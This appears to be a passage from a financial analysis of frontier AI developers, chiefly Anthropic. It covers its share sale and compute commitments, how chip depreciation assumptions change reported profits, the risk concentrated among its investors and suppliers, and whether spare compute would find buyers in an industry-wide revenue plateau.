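A company can raise money it doesn't have to repay by selling shares. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in November, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year while its compute commitments averaged $106 billion, the money would cover the gap for about two years. Staff costs and cloud companies' sales fees would shorten that time. Cash gives temporary protection against all four kinds of plateau.

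Anthropic is also asking customers to take on some of the risk. Kahn reports that the company offers large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending they can't cancel. This protection is still small. In June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of undelivered business, only about 15% of the commitments it expected to pay in the year from October.

### How many years does a chip last in the accounts?

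A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, rather than subtracting the whole price from the first year's profit. Accountants call this depreciation. A longer assumed life makes early profits look better, so critics suspect companies of choosing lives that are too long.

Suppose a company buys $30 billion of hardware, roughly enough for a gigawatt, and earns $9 billion a year from it after all other costs.

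| Assumed life | Depreciation each year | Reported profit in each of the first three years | Value left on the books after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10 billion | −$1 billion | nothing |
| 5 years | $6 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| 6 years | $5 billion | $4 billion | $15 billion |

The cash is the same in every row. If the chips became worthless after three years, the owner would have spent $30 billion to earn $27 billion. If it had assumed the chips would last six years, it would have reported $12 billion of profit over those three years and then had to write off the remaining $15 billion at once.

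Princeton CITP's estimate of one to three years covers only the time a chip stays competitive, while supporters of five or six years also include the less demanding work it does afterwards. Epoch AI's figures for chip lifespans are evidence against the shortest estimates, since popular designs often stayed in frontier training for more than three years. But a chip can remain in use while earning much less than it did when new. If most of its income comes in the first two years, spreading its cost evenly over six years will overstate early profits, even if the chip runs that long.

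A revenue plateau could shorten a chip's useful life by leaving too little work for older hardware. A developer that rents chips leaves the owner to estimate how long they will stay useful, and the owner will normally set a rent that recovers their cost over that period.

### If everyone cuts back at once

Most of these hedges move a loss from the developer to someone else. That works well when one developer fails and its competitors thrive. For instance, if Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, OpenAI might want Anthropic's data centres, and Broadcom, which also makes OpenAI's chips, could recover some of its losses from that business.

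An industry-wide revenue plateau would be much worse, because the same few companies hold several of the risks. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it cloud capacity and TPUs, has promised it more money, and guarantees Fluidstack's rent. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google could lose on all of these at once, when its own AI business would probably be weak too. Amazon and Microsoft are also investors and suppliers. Rijo reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026. In a slump, such gains could turn into losses.

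Outsiders can't easily see how large these risks are. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen business relationships. In only four did each side name the other. Akamai disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

Smaller suppliers may already be having trouble borrowing. Morgan Stanley roughly doubled the yield on about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre that Lambda operates, and still found few buyers. If such companies can't borrow, some of Anthropic's planned capacity won't arrive. That would reduce Anthropic's bills if its revenue plateaued, but it would be damaging if demand were still growing.

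### Would somebody else use the chips?

The usual reply is that someone will always have a use for cheap compute. The five largest frontier developers had about 38% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so there are plenty of other users. Google's TPU customers, for example, already include the trading firm Citadel and the US Department of Energy.

At those shares, the rest of the market could probably absorb a moderate cutback. If the five developers gave up a third of their compute, everyone else would have to use about 20% more, and the world's compute had been growing by more than that every few months. But new chips already on order would add to the surplus, and a cutback would be harder to absorb if the leading developers held a larger share. If they held 80% of the world's compute and gave up a third of it, everyone else would have to use well over twice as much as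 before.

The chips would probably keep running even then, but at much lower rents. Kan and colleagues put the price of TPU systems at about $35 billion per gigawatt. A buyer who got a gigawatt of used systems for $7 billion could make money at rents far too low to repay the original lenders. Scientists and start-ups would benefit from the cheap compute, and some might use it to develop better models. The lenders, guarantors and landlords who had paid for the hardware would still take the loss.
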